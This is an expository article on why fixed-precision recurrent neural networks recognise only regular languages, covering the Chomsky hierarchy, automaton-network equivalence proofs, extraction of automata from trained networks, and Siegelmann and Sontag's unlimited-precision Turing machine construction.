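# Why finite-memory recurrent networks recognise only regular languages, and what the Chomsky hierarchy says about neural sequence models

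## Formal languages, automata and recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, and its only memory of what it has read is a list of numbers that it carries from each step to the next. Formal language theory sorts problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them, so researchers can use it to state exactly what such a network can compute. A recurrent network that stores a fixed number of values, each in a fixed number of bits, has finitely many possible memory contents. It can therefore recognise only the regular languages, the lowest of the four classes in the Chomsky hierarchy.

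In practice, trained networks fail well before they reach the limit this result sets. Some fail on regular languages, which the theorem does not rule out, and others fail on harder languages at lengths for which they have more than enough memory. A failure can mean that the network lacks the memory or that training did not find a solution the network could represent, and these two causes are easy to confuse.

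*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) traces the link between neural networks and formal languages to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts proposed a model of artificial neurons that resembled a finite-state machine. In 1956, Kleene and Minsky developed this model into the basis of the theory of regular languages.

### Strings, languages and finite automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1} or {a, b}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from one alphabet. Both 1011 and the empty string, which has length zero, are strings over {0, 1}. A formal language is any set of strings over an alphabet, whether or not the strings mean anything. For example, the binary strings with an even number of 1s form a language with infinitely many strings, each of finite length.

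A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every string outside it, at any length. A machine that correctly classifies every string of up to a million symbols but misclassifies a longer one does not recognise the language.

The simplest machine in the theory is the finite automaton. Sipser's MIT lecture course *Intro to the Theory of Computation* (2020) defines it as a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton reads a string once from left to right, changing state at each symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it.

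Parity, the language of binary strings with an even number of 1s, needs only two states, Even and Odd. The automaton starts in Even, which is also its one accepting state. A 0 leaves the state as it is and a 1 switches it. On the string 1011 the run goes like this:

| Symbol read | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | Odd |
| 0 | Odd | Odd |
| 1 | Odd | Even |
| 1 | Even | Odd |

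The run ends in Odd, so the automaton correctly rejects 1011, which has three 1s. The same two states are enough for a string of a billion symbols, because the automaton stores only whether the number of 1s it has read is even.

The strings 10 and 111 both lead the automaton to Odd, so whatever symbols follow, it accepts both continued strings or neither. *The Chomsky Hierarchy* (Hunter, 2020) treats this interchangeability as central to what finite-state grammars can and cannot do. The same interchangeability explains why no finite automaton recognises a^n b^n, the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The automaton would need a separate state for every possible number of a's.

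### The Chomsky hierarchy

Languages like a^n b^n need a machine with more memory. Each machine in the table has a finite set of states, and the classes differ in the storage their machines add to it (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*).

| Class | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | The current state only | a\*b\*: any number of a's, then any number of b's |
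| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | State plus an unlimited stack; only the top item is accessible | a^n b^n |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | State plus a tape whose length is proportional to the input's; every cell is accessible | a^n b^n c^n |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | State plus an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

*Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) compares a stack to a pile of cafeteria trays, from which a machine can take back only the tray it put down last. A pushdown automaton can recognise a^n b^n by adding one item to its stack for each a, removing one for each b, and accepting if the stack empties exactly when the string ends. It cannot recognise a^n b^n c^n, because matching the b's empties the stack before the c's arrive. A linear bounded automaton can, by going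 back and forth over its tape and crossing off one a, one b and one c on each pass.

The Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a general computer. A Turing machine can accept the descriptions of halting machines by simulating the machine its input describes and accepting if the simulation stops. If the simulation never stops, the Turing machine also runs forever, so in the top class of the Chomsky hierarchy, "reject" has to include never giving an answer.

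Each class in the table contains every language in the class below it, plus others. For example, every regular language is also context-free.

The Chomsky hierarchy came out of linguistics. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Noam Chomsky asked what kind of grammar could generate all the sentences of English and nothing else. He showed that no finite-state grammar can, because constructions such as "if … then" nest inside one another without limit. In *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), he looked for systems stronger than finite automata and more structured than arbitrary Turing machines, and arrived at the hierarchy's four classes by placing successively heavier restrictions on grammars.

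### Recurrent networks

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave the simple recurrent network its usual form. At each step the network combines the current symbol with a copy of its own internal values from the step before. In the notation of Ackerman and Cybenko (2020), in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, the update is

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is a vector that encodes the symbol at step t, usually a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to that symbol. The hidden vector h_t holds the network's internal values after it reads that symbol. The matrices W and U and the vector b contain the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the network reads. The function f maps each entry separately into a bounded range. A common choice is tanh, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1.

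Like an automaton's transition function, the update takes the old state and a symbol and returns a new state. A network's state is everything it carries from one symbol to the next, which in the simple recurrent network is just h_t.

Parity shows how closely the two can match. Take a network with two hidden units, h1 and h2, both starting at 0. Let the symbol enter as the plain number 0 or 1, and let f be a threshold that returns 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. Set the weights so that

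h1 = f(x + h1' − h2' − 0.5)

h2 = f(x + h1' − h2' − 1.5)

where the primes mark the values from the previous step. The difference h1 − h2 is then 1 after an odd number of 1s and 0 after an even number. To see why, suppose that this holds for the previous step. The first unit switches on if the new symbol or the old difference is 1, and the second only if both are, so the new difference is 1 when exactly one of them is. On 1011 the pair (h1, h2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), stays there on the 0, goes to (1, 1) and returns to (1, 0). The final difference is 1, and a network that accepts only at difference 0 rejects the string, as the automaton did. A smooth f such as the logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1, behaves almost like the threshold once all the weights are multiplied by a large constant.

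Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the error signal used to adjust the weights tends to shrink as it passes back through many steps. Gated networks were designed to address this problem. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current symbol and the previous hidden vector, then multiplies entry by entry with another vector. Entries near 0 block the values they multiply, and entries near 1 let them through.

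The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the memory cells, and three gates. The forget gate controls how much of each old cell value is kept, the input gate controls how much new material is added, and the output gate controls how much of the cell appears in the hidden vector. An LSTM's state therefore consists of the memory cells and the hidden vector. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as a simpler alternative without separate memory cells. Its update gate sets the proportions in which the previous hidden vector and a newly computed candidate are mixed. Its reset gate controls how much of the previous vector goes into the candidate.

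### Testing a network on a language

The most direct test of recognition is to train a network on strings labelled as inside or outside the language and then test it on new ones. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, convert the last hidden vector into a probability of acceptance and accept the string if that probability is at least one half. Each string, however long, gives the network only one bit of feedback, at the end. The experimenter also has to supply strings outside the language, and as Delétang and colleagues point out, there is no general recipe for a finite set of them that suffices. Random strings often differ so much from strings in the language that a network can tell them apart without learning the rule. Butoi and colleagues therefore produce about half of their strings outside the language by making a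 few random edits to a string that belongs to it.

The other common test is next-symbol prediction. The network reads only strings from the language and, at each position, predicts which symbols may come next. In a^n b^n, either letter may follow aa, only b may follow aab, and the string must end after aabb. For parity, 0 and 1 are always possible, so the test is whether the network correctly predicts when the string may end. Language modelling is similar, but the network assigns each possible next symbol a probability. Prediction gives feedback at every step, though Butoi and colleagues found that adding next-symbol prediction or language modelling to accept/reject training helped in some cases and hurt in others.

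In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next letter in a string, then used its predictions to judge whether strings were grammatical. The network had three hidden units and was trained on 60,000 strings from a small finite-state grammar. A string counted as accepted if the network had rated every letter, and then the ending, as a possible continuation. The network classified 70,000 random strings without a mistake. This result somewhat overstates its ability, since 99.7% of the strings were ungrammatical and a random sequence of letters usually breaks such a grammar within a few steps. In harder tests, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings it was given, and it predicted the right continuations at every step of strings more than 100 letters long, although no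 training string had exceeded 30.

Length generalisation is correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training. It is the nearest an experiment can come to testing the "at any length" in the definition of recognising. Short strings alone cannot show whether a learner has found a rule or memorised a list. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, give the example of a learner that has seen a^n b^n only up to n = 10. A finite automaton with 22 states accepts exactly those strings: eleven states count the a's, ten track the b's still owed, and one rejects. It fits the data perfectly but fails at n = 11. Chomsky had made a similar point about English, arguing that capping sentence length would make a finite-state grammar possible but hardly better than a list.

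A network can fail such a test because no setting of its weights would solve the problem, or because training does not find a setting that would. The two-unit network above solves parity, so too little memory cannot explain a larger network's failure on it. Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks with five layers and about 64,000 parameters on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. (Their version of parity accepts strings with an odd number of 1s, which only swaps the accepting state.) The average accuracy across ten runs was 0.71, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. In a companion experiment, they used strings of up to 80 symbols to guide training and choose among checkpoints, and the best of 40 runs reached an accuracy of 1.00.

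Cleeremans and colleagues had met the same problem decades earlier, with a regular grammar in which each string's last letter depended on its first and the middle section followed the same rules in both cases. After 2.4 million letters of training, a network with 15 hidden units still could not tell which final letter was due. They then changed only how often each path through the middle section occurred, so that the frequencies differed slightly with the first letter. The set of legal strings and the size of the network stayed the same, but the network now predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of trials, even on test strings without the bias. The network could therefore have had better weights from the start, but the original training data gave too weak a signal for the learning procedure to find them.

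Failed training runs, however many, cannot show that an architecture lacks the capacity to recognise a language. That takes a proof covering every possible setting of the weights. Nor does a perfect score on strings of length 500 show that a model would succeed at length 5,000. Delétang and colleagues try to get closer to measuring capacity by training each model from ten random starting points and reporting the best result instead of the average, but even the best result shows only what training found.

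## Proof that a fixed-precision recurrent network is a finite automaton

There is a short proof that a fixed-precision recurrent network is a finite automaton, whatever its weights. At fixed precision, the network stores every number in the same finite number of bits, however long the input. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) proves that every simple recurrent network at fixed precision recognises a regular language, and that for every regular language, some such network recognises it.

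### From the network to an automaton

In a simple recurrent network with m hidden units and k bits per unit, each unit can hold at most 2^k different values, because k bits have only 2^k patterns. The hidden vector can therefore take at most 2^k × … × 2^k = 2^(mk) values, with one factor for each unit. For example, two units of 2 bits allow at most 4 × 4 = 16 hidden vectors.

The automaton follows in four steps:

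1. Make each possible hidden vector a state.
2. Make the network's initial hidden vector the start state.
3. For each state h and each symbol x, compute the network's own update, f(Wx + Uh + b), and let the transition lead to the state for the result. The result is always one of the 2^(mk) vectors, because the network stores it in the same bits.
4. Run the network's output layer on each vector, and mark the state as accepting if the network would accept there.

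The automaton and the network start in matching positions. If they match after n symbols, step 3 implies that they match after n + 1, so they match at the end of every string. Step 4 then implies that they accept the same strings. The automaton has finitely many states, so the language is regular. Writing the automaton out would usually be impossible, but a language is regular as long as such an automaton exists.

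### From an automaton to a network

To prove the converse, we construct weights that make a network simulate any given automaton. If the automaton has |Q| states and an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, Korsky and Berwick use |Q||Σ| hidden units, one for each pair of a symbol and a state. The function f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. At every step, exactly one unit should hold 1 and the others 0. If unit (x, q) holds 1, the automaton has just read x and is now in state q.

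The weights that maintain this pattern are all 0 or 1. The unit (x', q') receives a 1 from the input if the new symbol is x', and another 1 from the previous hidden vector if the automaton's old state leads to q' on x'. A bias of −1 is then added. Only the correct unit receives both 1s, so its value is 2 − 1 = 1. Every other unit receives at most one, so its value is 0. The output sums the units whose state is not accepting, so it is 0 for a string in the language and 1 for any other.

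For parity, with two states and two symbols, the construction has four units. It starts with (0, Even) at 1, where the 0 is an arbitrary choice because the network has read nothing yet. On 1011 the run goes like this:

| Symbol read | Unit at 1 before | Unit at 1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, Even) | (1, Odd) |
| 0 | (1, Odd) | (0, Odd) |
| 1 | (0, Odd) | (1, Even) |
| 1 | (1, Even) | (1, Odd) |

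The output is 1, so the network rejects the string.

Each hidden unit represents the last symbol as well as the state because one step of a simple recurrent network is a single layer, a weighted sum followed by f. A single layer cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, which parity requires. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) describe how to split the calculation over two steps, with the recurrent weights finishing it at the second. In the parity example, (0, Odd) and (1, Odd) are separate units that have the same effect on the next update.

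The equivalence is much older than Korsky and Berwick's paper and goes back to Kleene and Minsky in the 1950s. Kleene let each new value be any logical function of the old ones. Minsky gave the construction for units that only add up weighted inputs. Svete and Cotterell, in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, trace this construction, which already had one unit for each pair of a symbol and a state, to his 1954 work.

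Korsky and Berwick thought |Q||Σ| was probably the smallest possible number of units. But according to Svete and Cotterell, Indyk had already shown in 1995 that, for threshold units, a number proportional to |Σ|√|Q| is always enough and some automata need that many.

Smooth functions such as the logistic curve never output exactly 0 or 1, so small deviations could build up over a long string. Omlin and Giles solve this problem for second-order networks in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*. In these networks, each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit and an input entry. They use one unit per state plus an output unit, and every weight they set is +H or −H. In the simplest case, a unit feeds only itself. If H is below 4, any starting value then moves towards 0.5 and the network loses its record of the state. If H is above 4, there are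 two stable values, one low and one high, and each step moves the unit back towards the one it is near.

Omlin and Giles tested the method on a random automaton with 100 states. Their network had 101 units and made no errors on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each once H exceeded 6.3. They contrast this with trained networks, whose accuracy can fall as strings get longer because the values that represent the states drift. The drift is due to the weights that training found, since better weights for the same kind of network can be written down directly.

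Korsky and Berwick also prove the converse for GRUs, again with |Q||Σ| units. That proof is weaker because it replaces the logistic and tanh functions with rounded versions for which its equations hold exactly.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the network stores a fixed number of values, each with a fixed number of bits, that its update is deterministic, that it reads the string once, and that it has no memory outside its state.

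The proof works for any update rule, since step 3 uses the matrices W and U and the function f only to get from one vector to the next. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, state the theorem for an arbitrary transition function. With D stored values of k bits each, the automaton has 2^(kD) states. Applying the theorem to a new architecture only requires counting the bits it carries from step to step.

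| Architecture | Values carried between steps | Maximum number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network or GRU with m units | Hidden vector | 2^(mk) |
| LSTM with m units | Hidden vector and memory cells | 2^(2mk) |
| L stacked LSTM layers of m units | Both vectors in every layer | 2^(2Lmk) |
| Neural Turing machine with a tape of N × M numbers | The tape, plus s values in the controller and its heads | 2^((s + NM)k) |

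A neural Turing machine has a recurrent network, called the controller, that learns to read from and write to a separate grid of numbers. A grid of fixed size adds only a fixed number of values to the state, so at fixed precision the machine is still a finite automaton, despite its name.

The converse does depend on the form of the update, because its proof works by choosing weights for a particular formula. Every fixed-precision recurrent architecture can therefore recognise only regular languages, but some, including some state-space models, cannot recognise all of them.

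Fixed precision is the condition that researchers most often relax. A network needs about log2 n bits to count to n, so no fixed precision is enough for counting in strings of every length. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Svete, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) sorts published constructions by whether their precision is constant, grows logarithmically with string length, grows linearly with it, or is unbounded. With unbounded precision, a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) uses these different assumptions about precision to explain why the literature calls the same networks both Turing-complete and finite-state.

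A fixed-precision network is not automatically deterministic. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 gives 0, while 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) gives 1. Hardware and compilers sometimes reorder sums for speed. If the order varied between runs, the same string could lead to different states, and the network would not recognise one fixed language. Nowak and colleagues therefore require a fixed order of operations within each update, and each update must finish before the next begins.

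Reading the input in a single pass matters less, because a finite-state machine that can move back and forth over its input still recognises only regular languages. A network that can write notes of any length and read them back is a much more important exception, because it has more storage than its state.

An ordinary computer also has a fixed number of bits, so by the theorem it is a finite automaton. This objection comes up again with nested brackets.

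### Why the network fails on a^n b^n

The network with 2 units of 2 bits has only 16 states. If it reads each of the seventeen strings a, aa, aaa and so on, up to seventeen a's, at least two of them must leave it in the same state, by the pigeonhole principle. We can call these strings a^i and a^j, with i smaller than j.

The network is in the same state after reading a^i as after reading a^j. If it then reads i b's in each case, it ends in the same state, because it started from the same state and read the same symbols. It must therefore accept both a^i b^i and a^j b^i or reject both. Only the first string is in the language, so the network gets one of them wrong. Since i is at most 16 and j at most 17, that string has at most 33 symbols.

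Different networks make different errors. Suppose the two units form a counter from 0 to 15, adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. If the counter sticks at 15, the network cannot distinguish fifteen a's from sixteen, so it accepts a^16 b^15. If the counter wraps round to 0 after 15, seventeen a's give the same count as one, so the network accepts a^17 b. More training cannot remove the problem, because the argument applies to every setting of the weights.

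The pigeonhole argument gives a length by which an error must have occurred, but the first error usually comes earlier. An automaton that accepts a^n b^n only up to n = N needs 2N + 2 states, so it needs 22 states for N = 10, and 16 states are enough only up to N = 7.

Sharing a state does no harm on parity when the strings are interchangeable, as 10 and 111 are. A language is regular exactly when all strings over its alphabet fall into finitely many groups of interchangeable strings.

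### How loose the bound is

For networks of realistic size, the number of states is so large that the pigeonhole argument has no practical consequence. An LSTM with 10 units has 10 memory cells and 10 hidden values, which take up 640 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. It therefore has at most 2^640 states, or about 4.6 × 10^192, and no physical string could be long enough to use them all. With a two-symbol alphabet, the same LSTM has only 520 weights. Svete and Cotterell describe recurrent networks as very compact representations of large automata, whose transitions all come from one shared set of weights.

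The bound is also larger than necessary. Some 32-bit patterns do not represent numbers, and an LSTM computes its hidden vector from its cells and output gate, so many of the 2^640 combinations never occur.

The simplest way of counting has a much lower limit. Suppose one memory cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. Above that, the representable numbers are 2 apart. The sum 2^24 + 1 is exactly halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule rounds it down to 2^24. The cell then stays at 2^24 no matter how many more a's arrive, so the network wrongly accepts 2^24 + 5 a's followed by 2^24 b's. At a thousand symbols a second, the cell would stick after about four hours and 40 minutes.

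This limit applies to one counting scheme, which LSTMs can carry out and which makes them resemble counter machines. An LSTM that stored the count as digits across several cells could count higher if its gates could handle the carrying. Trained LSTMs fail at lengths far below either limit, so neither limit explains those failures.

### Automata recovered from trained networks

By the theorem, every trained network at fixed precision is a finite automaton, but it has far too many states to inspect. Researchers have therefore looked for a small automaton inside it by grouping hidden vectors that behave alike. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the method to Giles and colleagues in 1991, who clustered the hidden vectors and treated each cluster as a state. This worked well on networks trained on small artificial regular languages. Casey gave the method some theoretical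 support in 1996 by proving that a recurrent network that robustly models a regular language must organise its states to correspond to the language's automaton.

Weiss and colleagues later used L\*, a learning algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) summarises the approach. The first kind is whether a given string belongs to the language, which one can answer by running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, which is generally intractable to answer for a neural network. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposed automaton with a rough division of the network's hidden space into regions, which they refine where it is too coarse.

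In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how closely a trained network's states match those of the smallest automaton for its language. They generated about 500 random regular languages, whose smallest automata had up to 14 states, and trained a network for each on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden vector. Its accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the automata grew, and nonlinear classifiers did no better.

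Accuracy rose when Michalenko and colleagues merged a few of the automaton's states into "superstates". In a language of simple email addresses, for example, one of the first merges combined two states that both match a run of letters from a to d, one early in the address and one later. Merging always makes the classifier's task easier, because a classifier with only one state to choose from cannot be wrong. They therefore also merged states at random, and their chosen merges raised accuracy clearly more than the random ones.

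The superstates suggest that these networks had learned their languages only approximately. For any two states of the smallest automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that merged the two would therefore misclassify some string, though perhaps not one short or common enough to appear in a test. The merged automata also accept strings outside the original language. However, the hidden vectors may still encode the difference between merged states in a form that none of the classifiers could find.

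In at least one case, training produced a network whose automaton was exact. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 ReLU units to compute parity on every binary string of up to 10 symbols. After each pass through the data they extracted an automaton, counting two strings as the same state if they led to the same hidden vector. The automaton first grew into a complete tree, which amounts to a list of the training strings with their answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until the tree became a finite automaton. At that point the network also became correct on longer strings, and it remained so in tests at lengths of up to 10,000.

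Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the smoothness of the network. If two strings require the same outputs for every continuation, gradient descent can sometimes reduce the error fastest by moving their hidden vectors together. All 103,460 pairs that merged in their experiment agreed on every possible future output. The researchers also predict that merging requires enough training data and small enough initial weights. This is one reason why networks with enough memory for parity, like those of Butoi and colleagues, may learn parity in some runs and not in others. The analysis covers only tasks that a finite automaton can solve, so it does not show a similar way to learn a^n b^n.

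### Language models as probabilistic automata

A language model assigns probabilities to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the theorem has to be restated for probabilities. In a probabilistic finite automaton, each state has a probability for every transition out of it and a probability of stopping there, and these add up to 1. The probability of a string is the product of the transition probabilities along its path and the probability of stopping at the end. In one of Svete and Cotterell's examples, the string aba has probability 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0162.

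Svete and Cotterell prove that simple recurrent language models with threshold units are equivalent to deterministic probabilistic automata, in which each state has at most one transition for each symbol. With D units there are 2^D hidden vectors. Each becomes a state, and its transition probabilities are the network's next-symbol probabilities at that vector. For the converse they extend Minsky's construction, again with |Σ||Q| units, and write the transition probabilities into the output weights. They add that the finite-state argument applies to any network running on finite-precision hardware, so every recurrent language model in use is finite-state, though with a very large number of states.

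The converse can require more units when the automaton is probabilistic. Indyk's square-root bound no longer applies, and some automata need a number of units proportional to |Q|, because each state can have its own unrelated set of probabilities and the network has to compute them all from one shared set of output weights.

These networks cannot represent some probabilistic automata. In another of Svete and Cotterell's examples, the automaton reads an a and moves to one of two states with equal probability. One state repeats b with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each otherwise ends the string with c. Each further b makes it more likely that the automaton is in the first state, so the probability that c comes next keeps falling. It is 0.5 after a, 0.18 after ab and about 0.11 after abb, and it approaches 0.1 without reaching it. A deterministic automaton would therefore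 need a new state for every additional b.

The practical loss is small in this example because after nine b's the probability is so close to 0.1 that both round to the same 32-bit number. An exact match requires values that gain digits as the string grows, because the network has to track products such as 0.5 × 0.9^n. Svete, Nowak and colleagues prove that simple recurrent networks can represent any probabilistic finite automaton if their precision may grow in proportion to the string's length.

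## A Turing machine built from a network with unlimited precision

A fixed-precision network is a finite automaton because its state has a fixed number of bits. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, dropped that limit and proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine. Each unit only applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The extra power comes from the units' values, which may have as many digits as the computation needs, so a single unit can store a stack of any height.

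### A stack inside one number

The network uses the saturated-linear function σ, which returns 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. Every unit therefore holds a number from 0 to 1.

Siegelmann and Sontag write a stack of binary symbols as a fraction in base 4, with the top symbol as the first digit after the point. The digit 1 represents the symbol 0, the digit 3 represents the symbol 1, and the number 0 represents an empty stack. If the stack's current value is q, the operations are:

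- Push 0: q/4 + 1/4
- Push 1: q/4 + 3/4
- Read the top symbol: σ(4q − 2)
- Test whether the stack holds anything: σ(4q)
- Pop: 4q − 2t − 1, where t is the top symbol

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, and adding 1/4 or 3/4 writes the new digit into the vacant first place. Popping reverses this. Multiplying by 4 moves the top digit in front of the point, and subtracting 2t + 1 removes it. Three pushes and a pop go like this:

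| Operation | Calculation | Value | In base 4 | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Push 0 | 3/16 + 1/4 | 7/16 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |
| Push 1 | 7/64 + 3/4 | 55/64 | 0.313 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Pop | 4 × 55/64 − 2 − 1 | 7/16 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |

The network reads the top symbol correctly before and after the pop. Before the pop, it computes 4 × 55/64 − 2 = 1.4375, which σ cuts to 1. After the pop, the same formula gives −0.25, which σ raises to 0.

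The readings are exact because the encoding leaves a gap between stacks with different top symbols. A stack with 0 on top has a value between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value between 3/4 and 1. So 4q − 2 is never above 0 when the top symbol is 0 and never below 1 when it is 1. Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap. For example, 0.0111 and 0.1000 differ by only 1/16 although their top symbols differ, and longer stacks can be closer still, so no continuous function could read the top symbol from all of them. A threshold function could, but Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argues that it is unreasonable to expect a physical device to separate values that are arbitrarily close.

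### From two stacks to a tape

A machine with one stack can reach only the top item, but two stacks together work like a Turing machine's tape. One stack holds the cells to the left of the machine's head, with the nearest on top. The other holds the cell under the head and everything to its right.

Suppose the tape reads 1 0 1 1 and the head is on the third cell. The left stack holds 0 above 1, encoded as 7/16, and the right stack holds 1 above 1, encoded as 15/16. To write a 0 and move right, the network pops the right stack, leaving 3/4, and pushes 0 onto the left stack, giving 23/64. The tape now reads 1 0 0 1 and the head is on the fourth cell. Moving left transfers a symbol from the left stack to the right stack. An empty stack means the head has reached the end of the written part of the tape.

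The rest of the Turing machine is a finite control, which decides what to do from its current state and the symbols on top of the stacks. Units that hold only 0 or 1 can simulate it, as they can any finite automaton. The remaining difficulty is making the control choose a stack operation. Multiplying each possible result by 1 or 0 would do this, but these networks only add. In 1987 Pollack built a universal network from units that could multiply, and he conjectured that multiplication was necessary.

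Siegelmann and Sontag refuted this conjecture using an identity. If c is 0 or 1 and q is between 0 and 1, then σ(q + c − 1) = c × q, because σ(q) = q when c is 1 and σ(q − 1) = 0 when c is 0. The network computes the stack's next value for each of the four options (no change, push 0, push 1 and pop), uses the identity to set the three unwanted values to 0, and adds up the results.

A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine from a description of it, so a network that simulates a universal machine needs no new weights for a new task. The 1992 construction uses 1,058 units and takes four network steps for each Turing machine step. Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 journal version uses 886 units and takes one. Their first version, *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), used up to 100,000 units and was exponentially slower because it stored its stacks in unary.

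Only the network's state needs unlimited precision; the weights need little. Siegelmann notes that in one version of the construction, every weight is a fraction with a denominator of at most 4 and a numerator between −4 and 8.

Because these networks can simulate any Turing machine, no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a particular unit will ever take the value 0. For a network of threshold units, an algorithm can decide this by running the network until a state repeats, which must happen because the network has finitely many states.

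### Unlimited digits and extra steps

Researchers often summarise this result by saying that recurrent networks are Turing-complete. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that it assumes the state has unlimited precision and the network can keep computing after it has read the input, and that neither holds for the networks people train. They also think training is unlikely to find such a carefully arranged set of weights. Siegelmann and Sontag did not train their network, and their theorem shows only that suitable weights exist.

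Each symbol on the stack takes two binary digits, so a 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 binary digits of precision, can store a stack of 12 symbols exactly. Weiss and colleagues estimate that the format allows roughly 15 pushes of 0. That is close to the 16 that would fit if all 32 bits held digits, but some bits hold the number's sign and scale. The difference between 12 and 15 does not affect their argument.

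The effect of the thirteenth push depends on the symbol. After twelve 0s the value is about 0.33333331, and pushing another 0 rounds back to the same number. That symbol is lost, so the stack empties one pop too soon. After twelve 1s the value is 1 − 2^−24, the largest 32-bit number below 1, and pushing another 1 rounds to 1. Popping then gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the stack never empties, however often the network pops it. With 64-bit numbers, which have 53 bits of precision, the same problem appears at the twenty-seventh symbol.

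This limit comes from the encoding rather than the network's total memory. With 32 bits each, the 1,058 units hold 33,856 bits, but the construction keeps the whole tape in two numbers that can store only 24 symbols between them. A network that spread its stacks over more units could store far more symbols in the same number of bits.

The second assumption is that the network can keep computing for as long as it needs after the input ends. The 1992 network pushes the entire input onto a stack, starts the simulation three steps after the last symbol, and runs for as long as the Turing machine would, which may be forever. Trained networks usually have to answer as soon as they have read the last symbol. Weiss and colleagues note that a Turing machine limited to one step per symbol can use only as much tape as the input is long, so it recognises at most context-sensitive languages.

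Extra running time does not let a network recognise more languages if its precision is fixed. Such a network is a finite automaton, and Siegelmann proves that a finite automaton recognises only regular languages even if it may keep running after its input ends. It has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat one, and from then on it loops.

Extra digits help even without extra time, as Korsky and Berwick show for simple recurrent networks with ReLU units. Their network reads one symbol per step and checks whether brackets of several types are correctly nested. For two types, it stores the stack as a number s in base 5. A "(" changes s to (s + 2)/5 and a "[" changes it to (s + 4)/5. The matching closing brackets change it to 5s − 2 and 5s − 4. On the string ( [ ] ), s goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.88, 0.4 and back to 0.

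The network must divide by 5 when it reads an opening bracket and multiply by 5 when it reads a closing bracket, but a simple recurrent network uses the same recurrent weights at every step. Korsky and Berwick therefore use two units, one that always divides and one that always multiplies. Each input symbol also adds a large negative number to the unit that performs the wrong operation, and the ReLU sets that unit to 0.

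Some badly nested strings also return to 0, so a final value of 0 is not enough to accept a string. Two more units therefore become positive when a closing bracket has the wrong type. For example, if ")" arrives when s is 0.88, one of them takes the value 5 × 0.88 − 2 − 1 = 1.4. Another two units record that this has happened. Six units are enough for any number of bracket types.

Korsky and Berwick extend this to all context-free languages using a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, which states that every context-free language can be built from correctly nested brackets, a regular language and a relabelling of symbols. They conclude that simple networks with unlimited precision are at least as powerful as pushdown automata.

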